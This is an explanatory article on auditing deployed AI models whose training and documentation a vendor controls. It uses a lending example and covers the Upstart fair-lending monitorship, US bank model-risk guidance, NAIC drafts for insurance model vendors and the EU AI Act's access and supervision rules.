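# Auditing Deployed AI Models When Another Party Controls Their Training and Explanations

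## Who checks a deployed model and what each party can see

Auditing an AI model means checking how it behaves and how it was built against criteria set in advance, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. Banks, hospitals, insurers, employers and public bodies now use many models that they rent from the firms that trained them. They rely on those firms for access, documents and often the explanations they give to the people affected.

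For example, a lender that offers personal loans might use a vendor's model to score applicants. The vendor trained the model, runs it on its own servers and decides when to update it. The lender's website sends each application to the vendor, which returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or more. For each refusal, the vendor also supplies the reason that the lender prints in its letter, such as "credit history too short".

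This lender is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. The American company Upstart sells something close to it, and its *Fair lending* page reports more than 4 million customers and $57 billion in loans by March 2026. In an application to its regulator, Upstart (2020) described a loan form that carries the partner bank's brand and appears within the bank's website, but is on a subdomain that Upstart hosts. Applicants who believe they are dealing with their bank are therefore typing into Upstart's system. The bank can look up the top reasons for any approval or denial on a dashboard that Upstart also provides.

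### The parties and what each of them knows

The vendor is the *developer*. It trained the model and controls the training records, the updates and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour). It is the only party that can change the model. It knows what training data it used and the results of its own tests. It wants to attract customers and keep its methods from competitors.

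The lender is the *operator*, which EU law calls the deployer. It knows its applicants, its decisions and which borrowers repaid. It wants to make profitable loans and avoid trouble with the authorities. It can move the cut-off, overrule a score or drop the vendor, but it cannot repair a model that treats some group badly. Most of what it knows about the inside of the model comes from the vendor. Upstart states that it shares the results of its fairness tests with every lending partner, and it told the US bank regulator FDIC in a submission that it gives banks extensive documentation for their own oversight. This material is useful, but all of it is the vendor's description of its own work.

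The *applicant* knows their own file and the letter. They want the loan or, if refused, a true reason they can act on or contest. They can't tell from a single refusal how the model generally treats people like them.

A *regulator* has legal powers over the lender, the vendor or both, and what it can see depends largely on which powers it has. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer lending, gave the vendor Upstart a "no-action letter", a special regulatory status under which the agency reviewed changes to the model. In April 2022 Upstart notified the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables, which the agency needed time to evaluate. Upstart then asked the agency to end the arrangement, as it was free to do, and the agency did so. After that, Upstart could change its model without that review.

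The *auditor* tests claims about the model and reports a finding. It can't change anything directly, and it knows only what others hand over or what it can learn by testing. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the audited firm holds the model and the full data and discloses a subset of the data. The auditor computes a fairness measure on that subset, and a supervisory authority may later demand the full data to check whether the subset was representative. In the lender's case, the audited side is split between the lender, which holds the decisions and repayment records, and the vendor, which holds the model. An auditor hired by the lender may therefore have full access to the lender's offices and still be unable to see the model that produces the scores.

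### Model, system and version

People say "the model" for at least three different objects, and an audit finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The *model* is the trained function that turns an application into a prediction. The *system* is everything around it that turns the prediction into a result for a person: the software that cleans the application data, the cut-off, the generator of reasons, and any employee who can overrule the score. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report of Relman Colfax, a law firm that monitored Upstart for three years, describes a model that predicts the chance that a borrower will default and the chance that they will repay early. Further steps combine the two into an expected cash flow and translate that into an interest rate and a decision. A disparity between groups can enter at any of these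 steps. If the invented lender raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, approval rates would shift, perhaps unequally, even though the model had not changed.

The *version* is the exact set of weights and settings that runs on a given day. The Upstart monitor found approval disparities for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced them. Upstart updated its model before the monitor could finish the analysis, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future versions instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, warns that such changes can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that every certificate name the model version and configuration it covers, and lapse when these change materially. This would be hard for the lender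 to apply, because the vendor holds the record of which version scored an applicant on a given date.

### What an auditor can learn with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With *black-box access*, the auditor can send inputs and see only the outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect the weights and activations (the intermediate values the model computes) or run computations on them. *Outside-the-box access* covers the material around the model: training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results and, in a broad reading, conversations with staff. Some arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. A vendor might reveal only some internal values, or let the auditor run any analysis on the vendor's machines but not copy the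 weights.

| Access | What an auditor could find out about the lender's model | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether two applications that differ only in postcode get different scores; how often each group in a test set clears the cut-off | How the model treats applications that nobody tried; why it scores as it does |
| White-box | How the score responds to each entry in a file; whether the activations carry an applicant's race although the form never asks for it | Where the training data came from; why the vendor chose these variables |
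| Outside-the-box | Whom the training data left out; whether the vendor's own tests showed a gap before release | How the current version scores a particular applicant, unless the auditor can also query it |

Upstart's treatment of education illustrates the table. The company once grouped colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students. Before the monitor began testing, Upstart switched to grouping them by graduates' average income, with an adjustment for colleges where 80 per cent or more of the students belong to one racial group. An auditor could discover by submitting applications that changing the college changes the score, but needs the documents to learn how Upstart formed the groups and that it had formed them differently before.

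The monitor tested whether any single input to Upstart's model was likely to act as a close proxy for race, meaning a variable that helps the prediction solely or largely because it correlates with race, and found none. It cautioned that variables can also combine inside the model to act as a proxy, which its method could not detect. An auditor with white-box access could look for such combinations in the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its user's politics. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the chatbot's internal representations, they argue, that is stronger evidence of even treatment than any number of sample conversations. They concede that the tools for such inspection are imperfect.

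Development records may show an auditor where to look for problems without showing how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data or training procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They conclude that every audit needs, at a minimum, the ability to query the trained model. How much more access an audit needs is disputed.

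They also hold that the results of such queries are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is true of a model that the auditor runs on its own computer, but it is true of the lender's model only if the vendor's server gives the auditor the same version it gives applicants and treats the auditor's queries like any others. The auditor cannot establish either condition through queries alone.

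### What makes an auditor independent

Sources disagree on what makes an auditor "external". Cen and Alur use the word for auditors hired by the audited organisation, and keep "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *AI auditing* (2024) counts anyone who has a contract with the audited organisation as "internal". The same consultancy can therefore be external under one definition and internal under the other, so readers learn very little from a vendor's claim to have had an "external audit". It is more useful to ask who controls the auditor's pay, who chooses what it examines and who controls its report. If the answer to any of these is the developer or the operator, the auditor is not fully independent.

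Internal auditors, who are the vendor's or lender's own staff, usually have the best access, and their findings can lead to repairs before release, but they work for the company whose product they judge. In a commissioned audit, an outside firm is hired under a contract that determines what it can see and do. In a regulator-led audit, a public body tests the model or appoints someone else to test it, and it doesn't need the vendor's consent if the law gives it enough authority.

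One commissioning contract is public. It set up the Upstart monitorship, after the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center had raised concerns about the company's lending. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the Center, Upstart paid for the work, up to $1.75 million, and the monitor's pay could not depend on its findings. If costs passed $600,000 in the first year, the parties would negotiate savings, possibly by having fewer reports. The monitor chose the tests after hearing everyone's views, and Upstart could not dismiss it without good cause. The parties could comment on each draft, but the monitor had the final say over the text. However, no public report could give the specific results of any test, so readers could learn that there were approval disparities for Black applicants, but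 not their size. These are probably good terms for a commissioned audit. Brundage and colleagues report that most assessments of leading AI developers run under custom, confidential contracts, some of which keep even the evaluator's identity from the public.

Even when an auditor's pay does not depend on its findings, it may feel pressure to report favourably because it expects the next contract, or access to the next model, to depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues note this, and *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) makes the same point about repeat business. A rule of thumb in financial auditing is that a client that brings in more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees threatens the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below that share, because there are so few clients. Other work for the same client may also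 create pressure. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether an accounting firm such as PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative audit of a platform's algorithms if it also audits that platform's accounts.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or paying them from a central fund. The logic is sound, but Brundage and colleagues find little empirical evidence on how well such payment models work and decline to recommend one.

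Auditors whom nobody commissioned are the most independent but usually have the least access. The Student Borrower Protection Center was one such auditor in February 2020, when it published a study of lenders' use of education data. The Center concluded that Upstart's platform charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended minority-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this. The monitor, which later had much fuller access, took no position on the study and said only that its own methodology was different. To get inside access, the Center and the Legal Defense Fund had to sign an agreement not to sue over the platform's potential fair-lending violations while the agreement was in force.

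### Measuring unequal treatment and accuracy

Research on such audits often uses two measures. The first is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the lender, which approves 600 from group A and 510 from group B. The approval rates are 60 and 51 per cent, so the gap is 9 percentage points.

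Many auditors divide the lower approval rate by the higher one instead of subtracting. The result is the disparate impact ratio, or adverse impact ratio, which here is 51/60 = 0.85. Lafargue and colleagues give 0.8 as a frequent legal or regulatory minimum, which this lender would meet. The Upstart monitor looked for fairer alternatives whenever the ratio fell below 0.90, so this lender's ratio would have prompted a search. Lenders with the same gap can have very different ratios. A stricter lender that approves 15 per cent of group A and 6 per cent of group B also has a 9-point gap, but its ratio is 0.40.

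The size of the audit set also affects how precisely the auditor can measure the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error around the 9-point gap is about 4 points either way. With 100 in each group, it is about 14 points, so the auditor could not rule out a true gap of zero. The auditor must also know which group each applicant belongs to, which is not always possible. The Upstart monitor, for example, left out Native American and multiracial applicants because its estimates for these groups were not reliable enough.

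A gap is a reason to investigate and does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. The monitor wrote that in its experience credit models often show a significant disparity for at least one protected group. On its reading of the law in 2024, the next questions were whether the model served a legitimate business need and whether a less discriminatory model could also serve it. US rules have since changed, which affects the legal weight of a gap but not how it is calculated. The CFPB's notice on *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, records a final rule of 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact (unequal results without intent). The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*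 (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October.

The second number, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a score separates two classes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting half. Suppose three borrowers who repaid had scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two who defaulted had 0.6 and 0.2. The repayer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a repayer and a defaulter (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.0. AUROC can also measure how well a detector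 separates tampered models from honest ones.

AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If an update halved every score, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the lender would refuse all five borrowers because its cut-off is 0.5. The lender can compute AUROC only for people it lent to, since those it refused have no repayment record.

In the Upstart monitorship, the monitor and the company disagreed about how to decide how much accuracy a model could lose in exchange for being fairer. Less discriminatory models often score slightly worse on the measure the vendor optimised, which in Upstart's case was the accuracy of predicted cash flows, not AUROC. The monitor proposed to estimate the range within which the existing model's performance would probably fall, and to accept any fairer alternative inside that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly and attach the uncertainty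 to the difference between them. Upstart's test is better for deciding whether a difference exists, but the monitor was asking whether the difference would matter in practice, and acknowledged that a court might disagree with its approach. Upstart declined the recommendation, arguing that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. The contract obliged Upstart to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the parties had agreed not to enforce its terms in court. If Upstart refused a recommendation and did not relent within 30 days of notice, the two advocacy groups could end the agreement and were no longer bound by their promise not to sue over the platform's lending.

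### Where the evidence comes from

An auditor of the lender's model works from outputs, documents and explanations, and the audited party may produce all three. The scores come from the vendor's servers. The vendor's staff wrote the documentation and ran the tests it describes, and the vendor's software writes the reason given in each refusal letter, which may not be the real one. The audited party may also choose the sample of past decisions. Lafargue and colleagues study how a firm could pick records that look both fair and representative when its full data are not fair, and they cite the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them. Most vendors may well be honest, but a dishonest one can hand over much the same file, so the auditor needs at least one fact that the vendor did not supply to tell them apart.

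## Rules for banks and insurers that use a vendor's model

Supervisors of American banks and insurers have long dealt with this problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was issuing examination guidance on credit-scoring models as early as 1997. Regulators in both industries hold a firm responsible for the results of any model it uses, even if someone else built it. That gives the firm good reason to question its vendor, but it does not oblige the vendor to answer. Bank supervisors advise banks to test the vendor's model as best they can. Insurance regulators have drafted a scheme under which they would question vendors themselves and could forbid insurers to use the model of any vendor that refused to answer.

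### What a bank should do about a model it cannot open

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance on models, known as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the April 2011 guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring as withdrawn. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. If the lender in the running example is a bank, its vendor's score fits that definition.

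The agencies devote two paragraphs to vendors' products. They accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model, because the vendor may treat them as proprietary, but they say the same principles still apply. The bank's staff or an outside firm should validate the product, and the bank should understand its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor won't show it, or set a minimum that a vendor must disclose before a bank buys.

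The agencies describe validation as starting with *conceptual soundness*, which covers the model's design, its assumptions and the choice of data. Closed code hinders this step most, because the bank has little to rely on except the vendor's own account. The agencies suggest that, for some models, using interpretability measures (estimates of what drives a score) or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory.

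*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what later happened, and the bank can do it without seeing any code. Suppose the vendor gave 400 borrowers a score of about 0.8, meaning about 320 should repay. If only 280 do, the model is too optimistic about these borrowers, since a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be chance. The bank can raise its cut-off or adjust the scores, a correction that bankers call an overlay. But a three-year loan can take three years to show whether the score was right, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

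*Ongoing monitoring* means repeating such checks as products, customers and markets change. Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, though the agencies let them start earlier for urgent business needs if they limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The agencies also say that how often a bank validates a model should depend partly on how often the model changes. Yet their paragraphs on vendors contain no advice about getting notice of a change, and without notice the bank can't know that it is time to test again.

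The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. A bank's own experts may well have the knowledge and independence, but they have no standing at the vendor, and only the vendor can change the model.

The guidance is mainly about protecting the bank from financial loss. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses good borrowers from one group might cost the bank little, and a bank could follow all of the guidance without measuring the gap in approval rates between groups. Fair-lending law deals separately with the harm to those borrowers.

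### Which banks and models the guidance reaches

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They generally exclude banks at or below that size, except those with significant exposure to model risk because they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) likewise describes the guidance as generally not applying to smaller banks without such exposure, whereas the OCC tells banks that it applies to all community banks, subject to these limits. A small bank that made most of its loans through a vendor's online platform would seem to fall within the exception, but it would have to work that out itself or hear it from an examiner. Small banks are probably also the least able to build their own credit models, so the guidance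 is weakest for the banks likely to depend most on vendors.

The guidance does not bind banks. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC likewise writes that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. To criticise a bank for never validating its vendor's model, an examiner would therefore have to show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law. This also weakens the bank in negotiations, because a vendor that declines to share its validation report knows that the supervisor won't penalise the bank merely for lacking it.

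The guidance covers AI models other than generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), which the agencies excluded because they consider them novel and rapidly evolving. If the lender's vendor began to use a language model to write the reasons in refusal letters, the guidance would still cover the scoring model but not the language model. The agencies still expect a bank to decide what controls such a tool needs through its general risk management. In April the OCC said that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

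### The first insurance draft and the objections to it

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts common rules for states to adopt. A state regulator has broad power over the insurers it licenses, which must file their rates and underwriting rules (the rules for deciding whom to insure and on what terms) as state law requires. A company that only sells models to insurers may not have an insurance licence, in which case the regulator has little direct authority over it.

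The NAIC's working group on vendors first proposed compulsory registration. Its draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (9 December 2025) would have required a vendor to register before insurers could use its model or data in any function that directly affects consumers. Regulators would first have assessed the vendor's governance programme, meaning its procedures for developing, testing and changing models. A state could also have required a full filing for a particular model, for example because its methods were opaque or consumers had complained, and then approved or disapproved the model. Under the draft, regulators would have had only "limited regulatory jurisdiction" over vendors, but if a vendor denied access, the state could have barred insurers there from using its model.

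Insurers' trade groups objected first to the legal basis for requiring vendors to register. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) wrote in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) that it knew of no insurance code that allows a state to create such a regime. In letters the NAIC published in the same file, AHIP, which represents health insurers, asked how states would enforce the scheme without clear statutory authority, and a committee of annuity insurers asked why an insurer should face sanctions if its vendor fails to register. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the working group, listed legal authority among the main concerns at its 26 February meeting. The minutes, the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), contain no direct reply from any regulator on this point.

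The trade groups also predicted that vendors would leave. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) argued that many vendors would rather give up insurance customers than disclose how their models work, and that those who stayed would charge more. It said insurers would then have to abandon models they had invested heavily in, or rebuild them on other data. These forecasts come from interested parties, and APCIA did not say how many vendors would leave. The American InsurTech Council, which also opposed the draft, pointed out that more than half the states already let vendors file material directly on models for personal lines such as home and car insurance. Some vendors are evidently willing to accept state review.

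Lapham replied that the drafters had chosen registration over a full licence, and that no state would have to review every model. Nicole Crockett of Florida, the vice-chair, said that the group did not intend to disturb the marketplace and would consider the comments. On the consumer side, Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook compared registration to the forms a vendor fills in for any new client, and warned against narrowing the scope so early. He said that an insurer might, for example, buy poor data for marketing and cause large problems that nobody understood.

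Regulators conceded more on scope than on any other objection, though not on every point. One APCIA member thought that even a free internet search might count as third-party data. APCIA wanted to exempt firms that simply pass on government records. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada disagreed, and described a vendor that supplied drivers' violations from the motor vehicle departments of several states. The states had different laws on commercial violations, and insurers used the data without understanding which violations they could charge for under Nevada law, so premiums could be wrong even if the records were accurate.

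The annuity insurers argued that if regulators were going to approve vendors, insurers should be able to rely on that approval and save the cost of their own checks. The regulators have refused this throughout. Their drafts still require insurers to validate each model for their own business and secure access to the necessary information by contract. APCIA complained that insurers would in effect answer for vendors whose internal operations they do not control. This is accurate, but it would be equally true without registration. The regulators argue that they should question vendors directly because holding insurers responsible does not by itself produce the necessary information.

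### What vendors would disclose under the July draft

Regulators took about four months to drop compulsory registration. After the working group met on 23 March, they still expected to keep the requirement but would discuss narrower triggers for it, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). Two days later Lapham told the parent committee that members had agreed to start with pricing and underwriting alone, and that "registry" was a better name for what they had in mind, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). The group then discussed the draft in two closed sessions, on 9 April and 29 June. The version it published on 8 July, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), made registration voluntary, as ACLI and the annuity insurers had asked.

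| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance covered | All lines | Property and casualty (home, car, liability), as a first phase |
| Functions covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review (whether a treatment is warranted), marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Compulsory before insurers use the model | Voluntary |
| Vendor's governance | Regulators assess it before registration | Vendor describes it and attests to it |
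| Targeted evaluations when concerns arise | Yes | Not mentioned |
| If the vendor withholds information | State may disallow the model | State may prohibit insurers from using the model or data |

A vendor that registers would describe its ownership, responsible officers and governance, and say which insurers have bought its products. It would document its models' purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. It would also commit to answering regulators' requests within set times, which the draft leaves blank. On request it should supply model documentation, input and output specifications, validation and performance results, change logs, audit trails and "any fairness/bias testing results", though a vendor that never tested for bias would have no such results to supply.

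This is outside-the-box access in the terms of the previous section's access table. The draft's stated purposes include giving regulators direct access to models, but the list includes neither the weights nor a right to submit test cases. A regulator might obtain these as "other information reasonably necessary" to evaluate an insurer's filing, though a vendor might dispute that. The December list of filing requirements expressly included the main drivers of a prediction and the use of sensitive attributes or possible proxies for them, but the July list mentions neither.

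Each year a senior leader would have to attest that the governance programme works and that the vendor's models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. The December draft asked for "a senior officer". Wanchin Chou of Connecticut objected in February that a chief executive may not be qualified to sign, and the July draft requires the signer to have relevant technical expertise. Legal compliance is hard to attest to honestly, because whether a price is unlawful can depend on how the insurer combines the vendor's score with its own rating factors, which the vendor may never see.

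Vendors would also notify the registry of material modifications to a model, including its retirement, and regulators could ask for documents if a change seemed likely to alter the model's behaviour, risk or effect on consumers. The bank guidance has no such notice requirement. The draft doesn't define "material", so the vendor would be the first to judge whether a change must be reported, and it sets no deadline for reporting. It gives regulators access to the registry but doesn't mention access for insurers, so an insurer would still need a clause in its own contract to learn that its model had changed.

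Confidentiality would depend on the state. The NAIC notes that no state's open-records law applies to it, and promises to share material that a vendor marks confidential only with states that have authority to keep it secret. Some states may need new laws to qualify, and until they pass them, their regulators may see less than regulators in other states. Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data and models, told the February meeting that publishing material through the filing process could harm vendors' businesses, and that not every state protects filings. Vendors may also wonder how secure the store is. Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026), a law firm's review of the NAIC's year, reports that a cybersecurity incident at the NAIC in June had already raised that concern about a separate portal for insurers.

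Comments on the draft closed on 5 August. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) shows that the group heard from commenters on 12 August but didn't vote. Carlton Fields reports that some commenters wanted stronger protection for proprietary information and a more tailored attestation. Nevada's regulators said that a model's mathematics, weighting and methods deserve secrecy, but that consumers should be able to learn that an insurer used a vendor's model on them and what data went into it, so that they can correct errors. APCIA had earlier called it unworkable to put such duties on vendors, since vendors generally don't deal with consumers or know who the insurer's customers are. Nevada's proposal also covers telling consumers that the insurer used a vendor, which the insurer is well placed to do. A smaller team was to revise the draft for possible adoption at the autumn meeting, and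 the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) lists the group's session for 16 November.

### Reaching a vendor through its customers

The July draft relies on the regulator's power to tell every insurer in the state to stop using a vendor's model. The regulator may be unable to fine the vendor or search its offices, but a vendor that doesn't answer the regulator would lose its customers in that state. This power covers any vendor whose model an insurer uses in pricing or underwriting, whether or not the vendor is registered. Where a state cannot approve a vendor's model separately, the regulator evaluates it as part of the insurer's filing, and the insurer must show that the resulting rates are actuarially sound.

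The NAIC is trying something similar with credit rating agencies, whose ratings help determine how much capital insurers must hold against their investments. *NAIC Report* (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to test whether those ratings are reasonable and consistent. As a last resort, the NAIC could remove an agency from its list. The regulators acknowledge that only the federal securities regulator can regulate the agencies, but the eight agencies on the list produced data when the NAIC called for it in 2025. The case shows that firms outside a regulator's jurisdiction may cooperate to keep regulated customers, although these agencies are not AI vendors and presumably value their place on the list highly.

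A vendor of home-insurance models that refuses to hand over its change log will probably give in before it loses a whole state's business, if insurers are its main customers. Verisk's position in February suggests this, since its representative asked for a narrower scope and better secrecy but did not threaten to leave. A general technology company that earns little from insurance could just withdraw. AHIP feared that the makers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini would do this, and asked for an exemption. The July definitions probably exclude those systems, since they cover models built to set rates or guide underwriting. But a specialist vendor might build an underwriting product on top of one. The vendor would then have to answer for a base model it can't fully document, a problem APCIA had raised about vendors' underlying technology.

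A regulator would also hesitate to ban a popular model. Banning a model that only one insurer depends on is easy, but if half the home insurers in the state depend on it, a ban could force all of them to prepare new rates at once. The vendor knows this, and under the draft a refusal only "may" lead to a ban. The threat also works only against vendors that don't respond. A vendor that answers every request with selective or flattering documents will appear to the regulator to have complied. A named person must sign an attestation for the documents, but the draft sets no penalty for a false attestation and no longer includes the targeted evaluations that might have exposed one.

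Large insurers can sometimes dictate terms to vendors, but small insurers cannot. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute told the February meeting that a supplier of car-claims software had described insurers as having great economic power over it. She also said that insurers had put $500,000 to $600,000 into developing such software. If an insurer with a few thousand policies asks for validation records and the vendor offers only its standard contract, the insurer can sign without the records or do without the model. ACLI similarly argued that smaller insurers have less leverage to persuade vendors to take part in registration.

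The July draft would help this insurer in one way, by letting the regulator request the records itself and the vendor file its model directly with the state. The insurer's weak position would then no longer keep the regulator from learning about the model. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, said in February that he hoped registration would make vendors' models available to small companies too. But the records may be confidential, and the draft gives the insurer no right to see them, yet the insurer must still validate the model and ensure access by contract. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association had asked that vendors tell insurers about any concerns regulators raise, but the July draft doesn't require this. If the vendor refuses the regulator as well, a ban would apply to large and small insurers alike, but a large one is more likely to have the staff and claims data to build a replacement.

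## What AI laws and voluntary commitments let outsiders examine

American insurance regulators hope to reach vendors through their customers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties directly on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. It also places some duties on the operator. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the lender in the running example opened a branch in Dublin, the Act would treat its vendor as a provider even if the vendor had no office in Europe.

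In the United States, several states now regulate the developers of the most capable models, and six large AI companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. These measures address disasters rather than unfair loans, and they would matter to the lender only if its vendor built on one of those companies' models.

### Which European duties apply in December 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published nine days before that date and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates. Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already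 covers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. These sections contain almost all the duties that the vendor and the lender would owe each other, so for now they don't require the vendor to tell its Irish customer anything.

The Act's chapter on supervision kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, which applies to the whole Act except where it sets another date, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Supervisors therefore already have a right to see the documentation of high-risk systems, but the rules that define those systems and require providers to write the documentation don't apply for another year. A vendor that received a request now could probably answer that it had no documentation to provide.

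Some systems may still be exempt when the duties take effect in December 2027. The 2024 Act exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before its duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If the exemption works the same way with the new date, a vendor could launch a model in November 2027, retrain it monthly on new loan data, and argue that its design had never changed.

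The rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are further along. They took effect on 2 August 2025, though Eduverse shows that developers have until 2 August 2027 to make earlier models comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

### What each company in the chain owes the next

Suppose the vendor buys a component that estimates an applicant's income from bank transactions. Article 25 of the 2024 text, which the archive AGORA reproduces as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires the vendor and this supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The parties settle the details themselves, and the supplier's trade secrets stay protected. Most free and open-source components are exempt. Article 25 is not on the 2024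 list of breaches with EU-wide maximum fines, so a supplier that is slow to cooperate may risk little more than losing the customer.

Article 25 can also turn an operator into a provider if the operator puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and give the new one the technical access it can reasonably expect. This might come up with Upstart's loan form, which carries the partner bank's brand, though it is arguable whether a logo on the form counts as a logo on the scoring system. A bank might want to become the provider, because it would gain a right to technical access that an ordinary customer lacks, but it would then be responsible for the whole system's compliance.

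An ordinary customer receives instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The vendor must also write much fuller technical documentation of the design, training data and tests, but it must provide this to the authorities, not to the lender. The lender would get more than American bank guidance guarantees, but it would still have only the vendor's account of its own tests.

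Article 26 requires the lender to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and alert the vendor and the authority if it suspects a serious risk. The lender must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. In the running example, it may hold very few logs because the model runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor must keep the logs it controls for the same minimum period, which is short for a three-year loan. If the lender is a bank, complying with EU financial law on internal governance satisfies the monitoring duty, so the Act would add little to what the bank already does.

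Before first using the system, the lender must also assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights and report the result to the authority. Article 27 allows the lender to rely on an assessment the vendor already carried out.

None of these articles requires an independent audit of a credit-scoring system. The vendor checks its own system against the Act's requirements and declares that it conforms. The supervisor is the first outsider with a right to question that declaration.

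### What a supervisor may demand from the vendor

For systems that regulated financial institutions use in their services, the supervisor is normally the national authority that already oversees those institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* requires the provider to give the supervisor full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the supervisor needs it for its task. Where appropriate, the supervisor can connect remotely.

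Source code is harder to get. The supervisor must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and the supervisor must have exhausted the tests and checks it can make with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, but they also make the supervisor start with the material a dishonest provider can most easily manipulate. If the documents are complete and consistent, the supervisor may struggle to show that it needs the source code.

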